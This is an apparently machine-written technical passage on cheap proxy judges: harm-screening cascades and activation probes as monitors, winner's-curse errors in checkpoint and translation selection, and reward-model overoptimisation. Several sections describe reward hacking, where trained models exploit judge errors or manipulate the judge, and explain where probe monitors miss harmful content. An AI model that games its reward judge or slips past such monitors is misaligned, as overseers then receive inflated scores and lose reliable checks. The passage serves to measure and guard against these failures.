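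Operators can also run the cheap judge on messages already known to be harmful. If it catches 90 out of 100, the 95% interval for its catch rate is about 83% to 94%. This estimate is far more precise than one from any random audit they could afford, but it applies to real traffic only if the test messages resemble the harmful messages users send. Messages that the cheap judge caught in the past make a poor test set because they leave out everything it missed.

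A judge that works well in a cascade may be little help in estimating an average. With the same numbers, the cheap judge finds 90% of the harmful messages while escalating only 5% of traffic, so it is an excellent filter. But almost all the messages it escalates are harmless, and the squared correlation between its decisions and actual harm is only 0.0015. With a uniform random audit, prediction-powered inference would therefore save only 0.15% of the labels needed to estimate how common harmful messages are.

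### Escalating when the judge is unsure

To catch rare harms, the cheap judge sends whatever looks harmful to the expensive one. When the task is to choose the better of two answers, there is no suspicious answer to flag, so the natural rule is to escalate the pairs on which the cheap judge has low confidence. Huang and colleagues did this with judging programs, escalating low-confidence pairs to Olmo 2 7B. The combination was 5.0 points more accurate than Olmo 2 7B alone and ran 2.9 times as fast.

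Escalating doubtful cases to a larger model works only if the small judge is less certain when it is wrong. Lail and Markham had a small model score each answer eight times and treated a wide spread of scores as a sign of doubt. The spread only weakly predicted errors, with an AUROC of 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. Some wrong answers get the same wrong score every time, so they are never escalated. Lail and Markham tried three ways of using the larger model in doubtful cases and recommend none of them. They got better value by averaging eight scores from a small model and adding one sentence to its prompt about what mattered for the task. The best small model reached 85.8% accuracy this way, at 1.3 times the cost of scoring each answer once with the larger GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 itself, with eight scores per answer but without the extra sentence, reached 81.5% at five times the cost.

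A developer should test the cheap judge's confidence signal on a few hundred cases with target verdicts before building a cascade on it. Suppose the cheap judge is right 80% of the time overall and 95% of the time on the half where it is most confident. It then makes seven eighths of its mistakes on the other half, so escalating that half makes sense. If it is instead right 82% of the time on the confident half, the cascade would leave 45% of its mistakes uncorrected.

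Those labelled cases can also support a statistical guarantee. Suppose the developer wants the cheap judge to decide only where it disagrees with people less than 10% of the time. On 200 labelled cases above some confidence threshold, it disagrees on 12. If its true disagreement rate were 10% or more, there would be at most about a 3% chance of seeing so few, so the developer can accept the threshold with 95% confidence. Trying many thresholds and keeping the most convenient one would invalidate this calculation, because one of them may pass by luck. The developer can avoid this by starting with the strictest threshold, relaxing it in steps fixed in advance until one fails, and keeping the last one that passed.

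The guarantee holds only for new cases that resemble the labelled ones, and only on average across the cases the cheap judge decides itself. When harm is rare, a judge that clears everything can pass such a test, so a guarantee for screening has to cover harmful messages specifically. If the cheap judge catches all 29 harmful messages in a random sample, the operator can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of messages of that kind.

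Some systems drop uncertain cases instead of escalating them. Jung and colleagues proposed in 2024 that judges abstain when their confidence is low, but Dorner and colleagues point out that this can introduce a new bias if abstention is related to how well the model performs. For example, a model that gets 90% of 60 easy questions and 50% of 40 hard ones right has a true score of 74%. If the judge abstains on the hard questions and the developer ignores them, the score rises to 90%. Sending those 40 questions to the expensive judge costs more but keeps them in the average.

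### Probes as monitors

Using a probe as the first stage can add almost no computation, because the probe reads activations that the deployed model has already computed. A model with eight billion weights and 4,096 activations per layer needs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token. A linear probe, which multiplies each activation in one layer by a weight and adds up the results, needs about 8,000. A separate classifier with 400 million weights would add about 5% to the model's computation, and a judge as large as the model would add about 100% just to read the conversation.

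A cheaper first stage doesn't reduce the number of escalations. In the message example, replacing the cheap judge with a free probe that escalates the same 5% lowers the cost from 6 units to 5. If the probe has to escalate 7% to catch as many harmful messages, the cost rises to 7. To save money, the probe therefore has to be about as accurate as the judge it replaces, unless the second stage is also fairly cheap. An operator could instead keep both and escalate messages based on their combined scores. If the probe detects something the cheap judge misses, the combination can catch as many harmful messages with fewer escalations, and the probe adds almost nothing to the cost.

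A probe that screens for rare harms must be very accurate. If the scores of harmful and harmless messages follow two bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of the harmful messages while escalating 5% of the harmless ones takes an AUROC of about 0.98. The probe that Liu and colleagues built to predict correct answers had an AUROC of 0.789. That is good enough to estimate which questions a model will find hard, but a harm probe with the same AUROC would catch only about 31% of harmful messages while escalating 5% of harmless ones.

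A probe can score every token, so the operator also needs a rule for turning many scores into one decision. If the system escalates a conversation whenever one token exceeds a threshold, longer harmless conversations are more likely to be escalated. For example, if each harmless token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, about 10% of harmless conversations with 1,000 tokens would be escalated, and 63% of those with 10,000. Averaging the scores avoids this but can hide a short harmful passage in a long conversation. Averaging over a moving window of, say, 50 tokens is a compromise. With any of these rules, the operator should set the threshold by measuring false alarms on whole conversations of realistic length.

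A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, and only an operator with access to those activations can use it. A company that pays for access to a model through an interface usually has to judge the text instead. Further training may shift the model's activations, and the old threshold can then escalate too many messages or too few. An increase in escalations is easy to notice, but a decrease lowers costs and could be mistaken for a week with fewer suspicious messages. The operator should therefore rerun the known harmful messages after every update, even when the number of escalations looks normal.

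## What goes wrong when a proxy is used to choose a checkpoint or an answer?

A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest proxy score will often pick one that the proxy has overrated. This effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse, can occur even if no model was trained on the proxy's scores, because checkpoints can score near the top through luck as well as quality.

### The winner's curse

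Suppose the true quality of 20 checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the proxy's errors are independent of quality and have the same standard deviation. The variances add up to 2, so the proxy's scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the checkpoint with the highest score looks 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64 points better than average. True quality accounts for half of the variance and therefore, on average, half of that lead, so the chosen checkpoint is really 1.32 points better than average. The best of the 20 is 1.87 points better than average.

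Selecting by the proxy still helped, since a random pick would, on average, be no better than the mean checkpoint. The developer's choice was 0.55 points worse than the best checkpoint, but the developer would overstate its quality by 1.32 points.

If true quality has standard deviation *s*, the proxy's errors have standard deviation *e*, and *m* is the average maximum of that many draws from a standard bell curve, then

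reported lead = *m*√(*s*² + *e*²),
true lead = *ms*²/√(*s*² + *e*²).

The best available lead is *ms*, and the developer gets a fraction *s*/√(*s*² + *e*²) of it, which is also the expected correlation between the proxy and true quality. As the judge gets worse and *e* grows, the winner's reported lead rises but its true lead falls.

### More checkpoints or a better judge?

Testing more checkpoints gives the developer more to choose from, but on a fixed budget each one gets a less precise score. At a pass rate near one half, 2,500 tasks give a standard error of 1 point, so the example needs 50,000 judged answers. The table shows other ways to divide them, assuming the judge makes no mistakes and all error comes from sampling.

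| Checkpoints | Tasks for each | Standard error (points) | Reported lead | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.71 | 1.88 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 1.00 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| 40 | 1,250 | 1.41 | 3.74 | 1.25 |
| 80 | 625 | 2.00 | 5.43 | 1.09 |

The true lead peaks at around 20 tested checkpoints, but the reported lead keeps growing as more are tested. A developer who looked only at the winning score would conclude that testing 80 checkpoints worked best.

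The same trade-off applies to a cheaper judge. Suppose an accurate judge with an error of 0.5 points can score five checkpoints, and the one it picks has a true lead of 1.04 points. On the same budget, a judge with a quarter of the total cost per evaluation can score 20. If its error is 1 point, the true lead rises to 1.32 points, but if its error is 2 points, the lead falls to 0.84. The cheaper judge gives a larger lead only if its error is below about 1.5 points.

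These figures are based on the assumption that each checkpoint is an independent draw. Neighbouring checkpoints in one training run are often almost equally good, so comparing more of them adds many new scoring errors but little chance of finding a better checkpoint. Averaging each checkpoint's score with its neighbours' scores reduces the errors and avoids most of this problem.

### Errors that more data does not remove

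Using more tasks reduces sampling error but not the judge's systematic errors, such as a bias toward long answers. If each kind accounts for half of the error variance in the example, then even with unlimited tasks the judge would score the chosen checkpoint 2.29 points above average when it is really 1.52 points above.

Retesting the original winner on fresh tasks with the same judge removes only part of the overestimate. Its lead falls from 2.64 points to 1.98 on average, because it no longer benefits from a lucky draw of tasks, but that is still 0.66 points above its true lead of 1.32.

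A judge's systematic errors are more dangerous when it chooses among answers than among checkpoints, because a developer can generate hundreds of answers to each prompt. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a flaw that makes the judge score them above every sound answer. With one answer per prompt, 1% of users get a flawed answer. That rises to 15% if the judge picks the best of 16 answers, and to 63% if it picks the best of 100. A test of the judge on 200 random answers would include only about two with this flaw, so the judge could do very well on the test and still pick flawed answers for most prompts when choosing from 100.

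### Numbers and names in translation

Translation researchers have tested this kind of selection many times, often with minimum Bayes risk decoding. The system generates many candidate translations of a sentence. A metric such as COMET then scores each candidate against all the others, in place of a human reference, and the system keeps the one with the highest average score. A simpler method scores each candidate with a quality-estimation metric, which needs only the source sentence and the candidate.

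In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used this decoding method to look for errors in COMET. They generated 100 candidate translations between English and German for each of about 2,000 sentences. In one case, COMET chose a translation in which a musician left his band in 1980, although most of the candidates had the correct year, 1970.

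A program compared the numbers in each source sentence with those in the chosen translation, and the researchers checked the mismatches by hand. In translations chosen with BLEU, 4.4% of numbers were wrong, compared with 7.2% for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for the 2021 version. Translations chosen with COMET also had more errors in people's names, though the pattern was less clear. Both COMET versions led to fewer matches with the reference's names than BLEU did in translations into German, but only the 2021 version did so in translations into English. Even the translations chosen with BLEU matched fewer names than the system's ordinary translations did, so some of the name errors probably came from the quality of the candidates rather than from COMET.

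To find the cause, Amrhein and Sennrich changed single details in good translations and measured how far the 2020 COMET score fell. The average drop was 0.232 for a changed noun, 0.068 for a name and only 0.037 for a number. The differences remained when they used human references. A candidate with a wrong year can easily outscore a correct one if it reads slightly better elsewhere.

They then retrained COMET on its original data plus about 61,000 examples with deliberately altered numbers and names, which were given lower scores. This reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. The retrained versions' correlations with human rankings of systems stayed within 0.006 of the original's on average, so a developer who checked only that correlation would hardly have noticed a difference.

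### When other metrics confirm a false gain

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) found in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that selecting with one metric and evaluating with another can fail as a precaution. They generated 128 candidates per passage with Gemini 1.0 Pro and compared the chosen ones with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Selecting by MetricX, a learned metric on which lower is better, improved the MetricX score from 1.58 to 0.66 and the score on XCOMET-XXL, another learned metric, from 82.3 to 85.5.

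Human raters then marked errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Translations chosen by any single metric were generally no better than those from greedy decoding, and for Chinese to English, those chosen by MetricX were significantly worse. The raters found translations chosen by MetricX's quality-estimation version worse than greedy ones, even though they scored higher on six other learned metrics.

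Kovacs and colleagues found that selecting translations with one metric made them less accurate for most language pairs, though generally more fluent for widely used languages. In one Chinese sentence, a seller said that an order had not been sent yet and could go out in the afternoon. The translation selected by both MetricX and XCOMET-XXL reads well, but it has the seller say that the item was out of stock. Earlier studies had found that people preferred selected translations. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the results differ because older systems had more to gain in fluency, but they didn't test this, and they used only one rater per passage.

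In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied individual sentences translated from English to Chinese. Choosing among 20 candidates by COMET raised the average COMET score by 1.2 points and lowered BLEU by 4.3. People normally prefer the better-scoring system more than 90% of the time when the COMET gain is that large, but this rule of thumb is unreliable once COMET has been used to choose the translations. For about a third of sentences, COMET rose while chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, fell. Selecting by BLEURT distorted COMET scores in a similar but weaker way, probably because the two metrics were trained on similar data.

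Language-model judges have the same problem. When the grading model Prometheus 2 chose among Chinese-to-English translations, its average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET and chrF scores fell. When COMET chose instead, the average Prometheus score reached only 3.58.

The distortion was weaker when Pombal and colleagues used metrics to choose 80,000 training examples from a pool of ten million. Models still scored highest on the metric used to choose their training examples, but on most other metrics they also beat models trained on random examples. The scores could show that filtering helped, but not which metric was the best filter.

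### When selection really helps

In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used a small quality-estimation metric to choose among up to 1,024 candidate translations. For English to Japanese, four bilingual annotators scored 50 passages for each model size.

| Weights in the translation model | Human score, one candidate | Human score, best of 1,024 |
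|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

These large gains by human judgement seem to contradict the results with Gemini. Part of the explanation may be that Tan and colleagues drew the single candidate used for comparison at random. A random draw is often worse than greedy decoding, so selection may have gained a lot just by avoiding bad draws. The gains were also much larger for the small models. The winner's-curse formula predicts this if small models' candidates vary more in quality, because a larger *s* means there are more real differences for the metric to detect.

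The result was different for Icelandic, which has much less training text. As the number of candidates grew, every learned metric's score rose, but word-overlap scores fell for all models except the largest. Tan and colleagues found that the selected translations often contained words from unrelated languages such as Chinese, and that the learned metrics did not penalise this.

A drop in BLEU, which measures word overlap, doesn't prove that selection has failed. In the widely used languages, BLEU also declined slightly beyond about 32 candidates, but human scores for Japanese were much better with 1,024 candidates than with one. To tell whether selection has failed, a developer who sees learned metrics rise and BLEU fall has to read some of the translations or pay someone who knows the language to do it.

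In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the translation competition's organisers, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), warned that their automatic scores might favour systems that select among candidate translations. They said a ranking based on human evaluation would replace the preliminary one.

Metrics are still weak on names. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, planted errors in the human references and tested eight common metrics. None detected wrong names, and these errors reversed the order of up to 8 of 36 pairs of translation systems. The errors were in the references, not the translations, so this doesn't directly measure how often selection would favour a wrong name, but it suggests that switching to a newer metric won't solve the problem.

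### Better FID without better pictures

Selection can also improve an image score without changing the pictures. Inception-v3, the network used to compute the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), learned its features from ImageNet, a dataset of labelled photographs with no category for faces. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) mapped which parts of generated portraits affected FID most and found that they were mainly outside the face, in areas with objects such as seat belts and bow ties.

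They then generated 250,000 portraits and, without changing any of them, searched for a way to sample 50,000 with the lowest FID. To check whether the selected portraits were better, they computed the same distance with features from other networks. The values are comparable only within a row.

| Feature network | Random portraits | Selected portraits | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, used for selection | 5.30 | 1.78 | 66% |
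| ResNet-50, also trained on ImageNet categories | 6.11 | 3.85 | 37% |
| SwAV, trained without category labels | 1.42 | 1.24 | 13% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 2.76 | 2.64 | 4% |

The researchers saw no clear improvement in the portraits, although a 66% fall would normally count as a breakthrough. The portraits most likely and least likely to be selected had visible faults about equally often. A developer who used ResNet-50 as an independent check on Inception-v3 would have seen a false improvement of 37%, because both networks learned the same categories.

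This search was much more aggressive than ordinary checkpoint selection, but a similar error can happen by accident. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared two portrait generators with about the same FID, one of which had been trained with the help of an ImageNet-trained network. That generator produced more distorted faces and scored worse on the CLIP-based distance.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID highly dependable for following a single training run, and their view seems to rest partly on conversations with people who had trained over 10,000 image models. FID is more likely to mislead a developer who compares different designs or training methods, because one may happen to reproduce ImageNet-like details better. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend confirming any gain with a network that was not trained on ImageNet, which requires one more pass over each image but no new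 images.

### Re-scoring a shortlist

A developer can use the proxy to shortlist several candidates and the target measure to choose among them. In the example with 20 checkpoints, suppose the developer re-scores the proxy's top five with a target measure that has negligible error. The chosen checkpoint is on average about 1.8 points better than the average checkpoint, compared with 1.32 for the proxy's first choice and 1.87 for the best available. Re-scoring a quarter of the checkpoints recovers most of what is lost by relying on the proxy alone. The best checkpoint is missing from the top five about one time in five, but another good one is usually there.

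For the how-to project, re-scoring five checkpoints with GPT-5 on all 7,000 tasks would cost $75, compared with $300 for all 20. This would remove the errors that How2Judge adds, but not those it learned from GPT-5. Human re-scoring would address both, but it costs $18 per procedure, or $18,000 for 200 procedures from each of five checkpoints. Even if the checkpoints were compared on the same 200 tasks, the difference between two similar ones would have a standard error of about 2 points, which is too imprecise to choose between them, so the money is better spent on checking the selected checkpoint.

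When choosing among answers, the shortlist has to be short enough to score on every request. According to timings by Larionov and colleagues, xCOMET-XXL takes about 0.05 seconds per translation on a consumer graphics card. At that rate, scoring 128 candidates would take 6.4 seconds, while scoring only the eight ranked highest by a smaller metric would take 0.4 seconds. Shortlisting reduces the work even more in minimum Bayes risk decoding, which compares candidates with one another. Cutting 128 candidates to 32 reduces the number of comparisons from about 16,000 to about 1,000. Kovacs and colleagues used quality-estimation metrics to cut the candidates to 32 before comparing them.

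Re-scoring is also useful when the proxy chooses a prompt. In *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for a prompt that would help a language model find unfair clauses in online contracts. They trained small classifiers to predict which clauses the model would get right with each candidate prompt, instead of running each prompt on 200 clauses.

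| How the search scored prompts | Proxy's accuracy in validation | Final prompt's average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression | 93% | 0.69 |
| Small neural network | 93% | 0.73 |
| Real model calls | – | 0.74 |

The two classifiers had the same validation accuracy, but one led to a much better prompt. There was only one final prompt for each, so the difference could be luck. It could also arise because the validation data came from ordinary prompts, while the search looks for prompts with unusually high predicted scores. The paper warns that if the proxy vastly overestimates a prompt, the search is likely to choose it.

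Collecting training data for the proxy, a classifier, took 15,000 calls to the language model. Each step of the search then took 88 calls instead of 888, so the savings exceeded the initial 15,000 calls after 19 steps. An average search had 35 steps, for which the total falls from about 31,000 calls to 18,000. Testing the proxy's five top-rated prompts on 200 real clauses each would add only 1,000 calls and would probably expose any prompt the proxy had badly overrated.

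### Combining judges that make different mistakes

If two judges each have an error of 1 point and their errors are independent, averaging their scores reduces the error to 0.71. In the 20-checkpoint example, the true lead then rises from 1.32 to 1.52. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the lead rises only to 1.35. A second judge with different training data is therefore a much better choice than a slightly newer version of the first, if both cost the same.

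Kovacs and colleagues tested this by ranking the 128 candidates on each of several metrics, including word-overlap ones, and choosing the candidate with the best average rank. Human raters found the chosen translations significantly better than greedy ones, and they were the best in five of the six language pairs. In the example with the seller, COMET and a quality-estimation metric gave the out-of-stock translation low scores, so it was not chosen.

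*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) instead used round-robin votes between candidates. It reports a much higher correlation with human judgement than standard metric-based selection achieves.

Averaging the judges' scores can't correct a mistake they all share, such as overlooking wrong names. To catch wrong numbers, a developer can add a program like the one Amrhein and Sennrich used to count mismatches, and reject the candidates it flags. The program takes almost no compute, but it also flags correct translations such as "15:00" for "3 pm". In their tests, it wrongly flagged about 3% of numbers.

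### A final test with fresh data and another judge

Developers should not report the same score they used to select a checkpoint or an answer. The final test needs fresh tasks, which remove the effect of luck in the selection, and a judge with different errors, which can expose at least some of the systematic error. For this reason, Olmo 3's developers kept four benchmarks out of development. In the how-to project, Gemini's scores were more informative than those of GPT-5, which was How2Judge's teacher.

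Human grading is the safest check on systematic errors. Grading 200 procedures from the chosen checkpoint would cost $3,600. This would expose a badly inflated score but could not confirm a 1-point improvement.

Pombal and colleagues offer a cheaper correction for translation, MintAdjust, which needs no human labels. It trains a regression to predict the selecting metric's score from other metrics' scores, using translations that the selecting metric did not help choose. The developer then uses the prediction in place of the inflated score for selected translations. On the 2024 competition data, MintAdjust ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. But if the other metrics share the selecting metric's blind spot, the corrected score will have it too.

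A final test also becomes less informative with repeated use. If the chosen checkpoint does badly and the developer tries others until one passes, the test has become another round of selection. With five equally good checkpoints and a standard error of 3 points, the best score would be about 3.5 points too high on average. A developer who expects several attempts should set aside separate tasks for each one before starting.

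## What goes wrong when a model is trained on a proxy's scores?

Training a model on a proxy judge's scores changes the model's outputs, and the judge's error rates change as a result, whereas using the scores to select a checkpoint doesn't change any of the checkpoints.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 how-to procedures, of which 300 are good. How2Judge, at the error rates from its human check, accepts 244 of the good ones and 143 of the bad ones, for a reported pass rate of 38.7%. Training then makes each accepted procedure twice as likely relative to each rejected one. The reported rate rises to 55.8%, while the true rate rises from 30% to 39.2%. The judge hasn't changed, but its false-pass rate (the share of bad procedures it accepts) rises from 20.4% to 33.9%, because the bad procedures it accepts have become more common relative to the ones it rejects. If training continues until the judge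 accepts everything the model writes, the reported rate reaches 100% but the true rate reaches only 63%.

The model in that example still improves, but it may not if hiding a failure is easier to learn than avoiding it. For instance, a confident tone works on every prompt, whereas a 30-day wait belongs in very few procedures. Suppose the true pass rate stays at 30% while the false-pass rate rises from 20.4% to 40%. The reported rate is then 0.3 × 0.814 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 52.4%, a gain of almost 14 points without any real improvement. If the confident tone also replaces correct content, the true rate falls while the reported rate keeps rising, which is overoptimisation.

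### The 2022 experiment

To measure this effect, researchers need a target they can consult many thousands of times. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with six billion weights in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with between three million and three billion weights. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

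They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model by its KL divergence from the original. This is the average of ln(*P*_new / *P*_old) over the new model's answers, where *P*_new and *P*_old are the probabilities the new and old models give to an answer. If the new model always gives an answer that the old one gave one time in eight, the KL divergence is ln 8, or about 2.1. For best-of-n it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000.

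With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score for best-of-n followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*).

The original model's score is zero. The constants *α* and *β* differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, *α* sets how much optimisation improves the target score, and *β* sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that gain.

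Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is *α* − 2*βd*, so the peak is at *d* = *α*/2*β* and its height is *α*²/4*β*. For reinforcement learning, the slope is *α* − *β* − *β* ln *d*, so the peak is at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1) and its height is *β* times that value of *d*. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak's *d* for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak's *d* for reinforcement learning.

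For example, if *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates per prompt. Sixteen candidates give 79% of that gain. Few developers generate 1,400 answers to a prompt, but reinforcement learning can easily go past its peak because each step starts from the model the previous step produced.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000.

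### What a smaller judge costs in training

With a smaller proxy, the true score peaks lower and earlier. In reinforcement learning, *α* was nearly the same for every proxy size, while *β* fell steadily as the proxies grew. Small changes in *β* have a large effect because *β* is in the exponent of the formula for the peak. If *α* is four times *β*, cutting *β* by 10% moves the peak 56% further out and raises it by 40%. Testing the judge on ordinary outputs doesn't measure this benefit of a larger proxy.

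More training data helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons made a difference, but repeating the same comparisons four times didn't. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust, whether that loss comes from size or data. If that holds, a developer who can't afford a larger proxy can partly make up for it with more labels. But as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, they gave no formula for the effect of data, so developers can't calculate how many labels would replace a larger proxy.

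Increasing the size of the model in training from 1.2 billion to six billion weights reduced the gain from optimisation, since the larger model started out better, but barely changed the *d* at which the model peaked.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on recorded preferences. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted GPT-4's preferences for the resulting answers about twice as closely as a quadratic curve did. Removing the separate proxy therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because the preference data are still a proxy for the target.

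A developer has to estimate *α* and *β* for each new judge, and can do so from two target scores. If best-of-n gains 0.8 points at *d* = 1 and 1.2 points at *d* = 2, *α* is 1, *β* is 0.2 and the predicted peak is at *d* = 2.5. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the gains. If the second gain were 1.3, the predicted peak would move to *d* = 3.2.

The gold model is also an easier target than people. It had the same architecture as its proxies, and the results could not reveal any flaw they all shared. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between labels and what people want. In a real project, a model could therefore start getting worse at what people want while even its gold score is still rising.

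### The KL penalty

Many developers subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, so that the model loses reward for moving away from its starting point. In the 2022 experiment, this penalty worked only as early stopping. At a given distance from the starting point, it raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Even so, a penalty applies to useful and harmful changes alike. A model may move as far from its starting point by learning to sound confident as by learning to include missing steps. The penalty is a reasonable way to slow training down, but the developer still needs target scores to decide when to stop.

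### Goodhart's law

Overoptimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton explained their curves using an existing division of the law into four kinds.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the winner's curse from checkpoint selection, where part of every high score is random error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, average quality still rises with the proxy score, though by less than the score does, so this kind of Goodhart alone can't explain the peak.

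*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when training pushes outputs outside the range of the judge's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the judge learns to reward length, and the model then writes answers far longer than any in the data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think this is the main reason the gold score falls.

In *causal* Goodhart, the judge rewards something that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but adding words to an answer doesn't make it informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the model manipulates the judge. The researchers thought their own models were too weak to do this, and that their formulas might break down once models could.

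Retraining the judge on the model's current outputs is the natural remedy for the extremal kind, since it brings those outputs back into the judge's range. The reinforcement-learning formula gives a rough idea of the benefit. If the developer trains a fresh proxy for each of *k* rounds, and each round covers a distance *d*/*k*, the rounds add up to

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d* + *β* ln *k*).

The peak is then *k* times as far out and *k* times as high. The calculation assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same in every round, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds, so four rounds may not produce a fourfold gain.

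The cost of retraining depends on who provides the labels. At the how-to project's prices, 10,000 new verdicts per round would cost about $21 from GPT-5 and $180,000 from people. But a model could still exploit GPT-5's errors if GPT-5 provides the labels.

### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

A proxy can be exploitable even if it ranks every answer correctly. Suppose three answers to a prompt have target scores of 0, 4 and 10, and the proxy gives them 0, 9 and 10. A model that gives the worst and best answers half the time each averages 5 on both measures. If it is then trained to always give the middle answer, its proxy average rises to 9 and its target average falls to 4.

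Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). If a model can mix its behaviours in any proportion, a proxy is safe to optimise only if it ranks all possible models exactly as the target does, or gives them all the same score, which provides no training signal. Safe but imperfect proxies can exist when only a limited set of models is possible. Training can produce a very wide range of models, so a developer should assume that a judge is exploitable and measure how long they can train against it before performance on the target falls.

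What goes wrong depends partly on how rare the judge's worst errors are. Suppose a reward model overrates one answer in a million by 1,000 points. A model that learns to give such answers one time in a thousand gains a point on average, with a KL divergence of only 0.006. If the reward model instead overrates one answer in a trillion by a million points, the same gain takes a KL divergence of about 0.00001, and no ordinary KL penalty would prevent the model from learning to exploit either error.

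Kwa and colleagues showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the original model and being no better than it. If the errors follow a bell curve, raising the average error by one standard deviation requires a KL divergence from the original model of at least 0.5. The reward models they tested looked closer to the bell-curve case.

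A judge that returns pass or fail, or a score from 0 to 9, can't overrate an answer by 1,000 points, so it can't fail in quite this way. This is a small argument for bounded scores in training, though a model can still exploit many modest errors in the judge's scores.

### Judges with rubrics

In newer experiments, the reward comes from a language-model judge that uses a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with seven billion weights on medical and science questions. For each subject, they ran the training once with GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap OpenAI model, as the judge, and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a much stronger open-weight model. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the outputs, but its grades were not used in training.

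Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. Early in the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, all three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits, and by the end they rejected 65%. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The share still rose by about 25 points in medical runs that started with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion weights.

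The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the cases, the judge credited an answer that met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer didn't state, and in most of the rest it accepted a related point or a vague mention of the topic. Developers can reduce the first kind of mistake by splitting compound criteria into separate ones, which costs little if the judge grades them all in one call.

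In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the target more closely during training. Their main model had eight billion weights, and GPT-4o-mini again supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, also graded the model's answers to questions from two benchmarks outside the training data. The table shows Sonnet's scores alongside those from Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, which GPT-4.1 graded on HealthBench, the benchmark of medical conversations.

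| Training judge | Outside test | Peak score (%) | Score at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (Yang) | HealthBench-Hard | 31.2, near step 240 | about 28, step 600 |
| GPT-4o-mini (Yang) | ResearchQA, science | 67.5, near step 200 | about 46, step 600 |
| GPT-4o-mini (Mahmoud) | HealthBench | 29.3, step 200 | 27.7, step 450 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (Mahmoud) | HealthBench | 31.9, step 350 | 31.6, step 450 |

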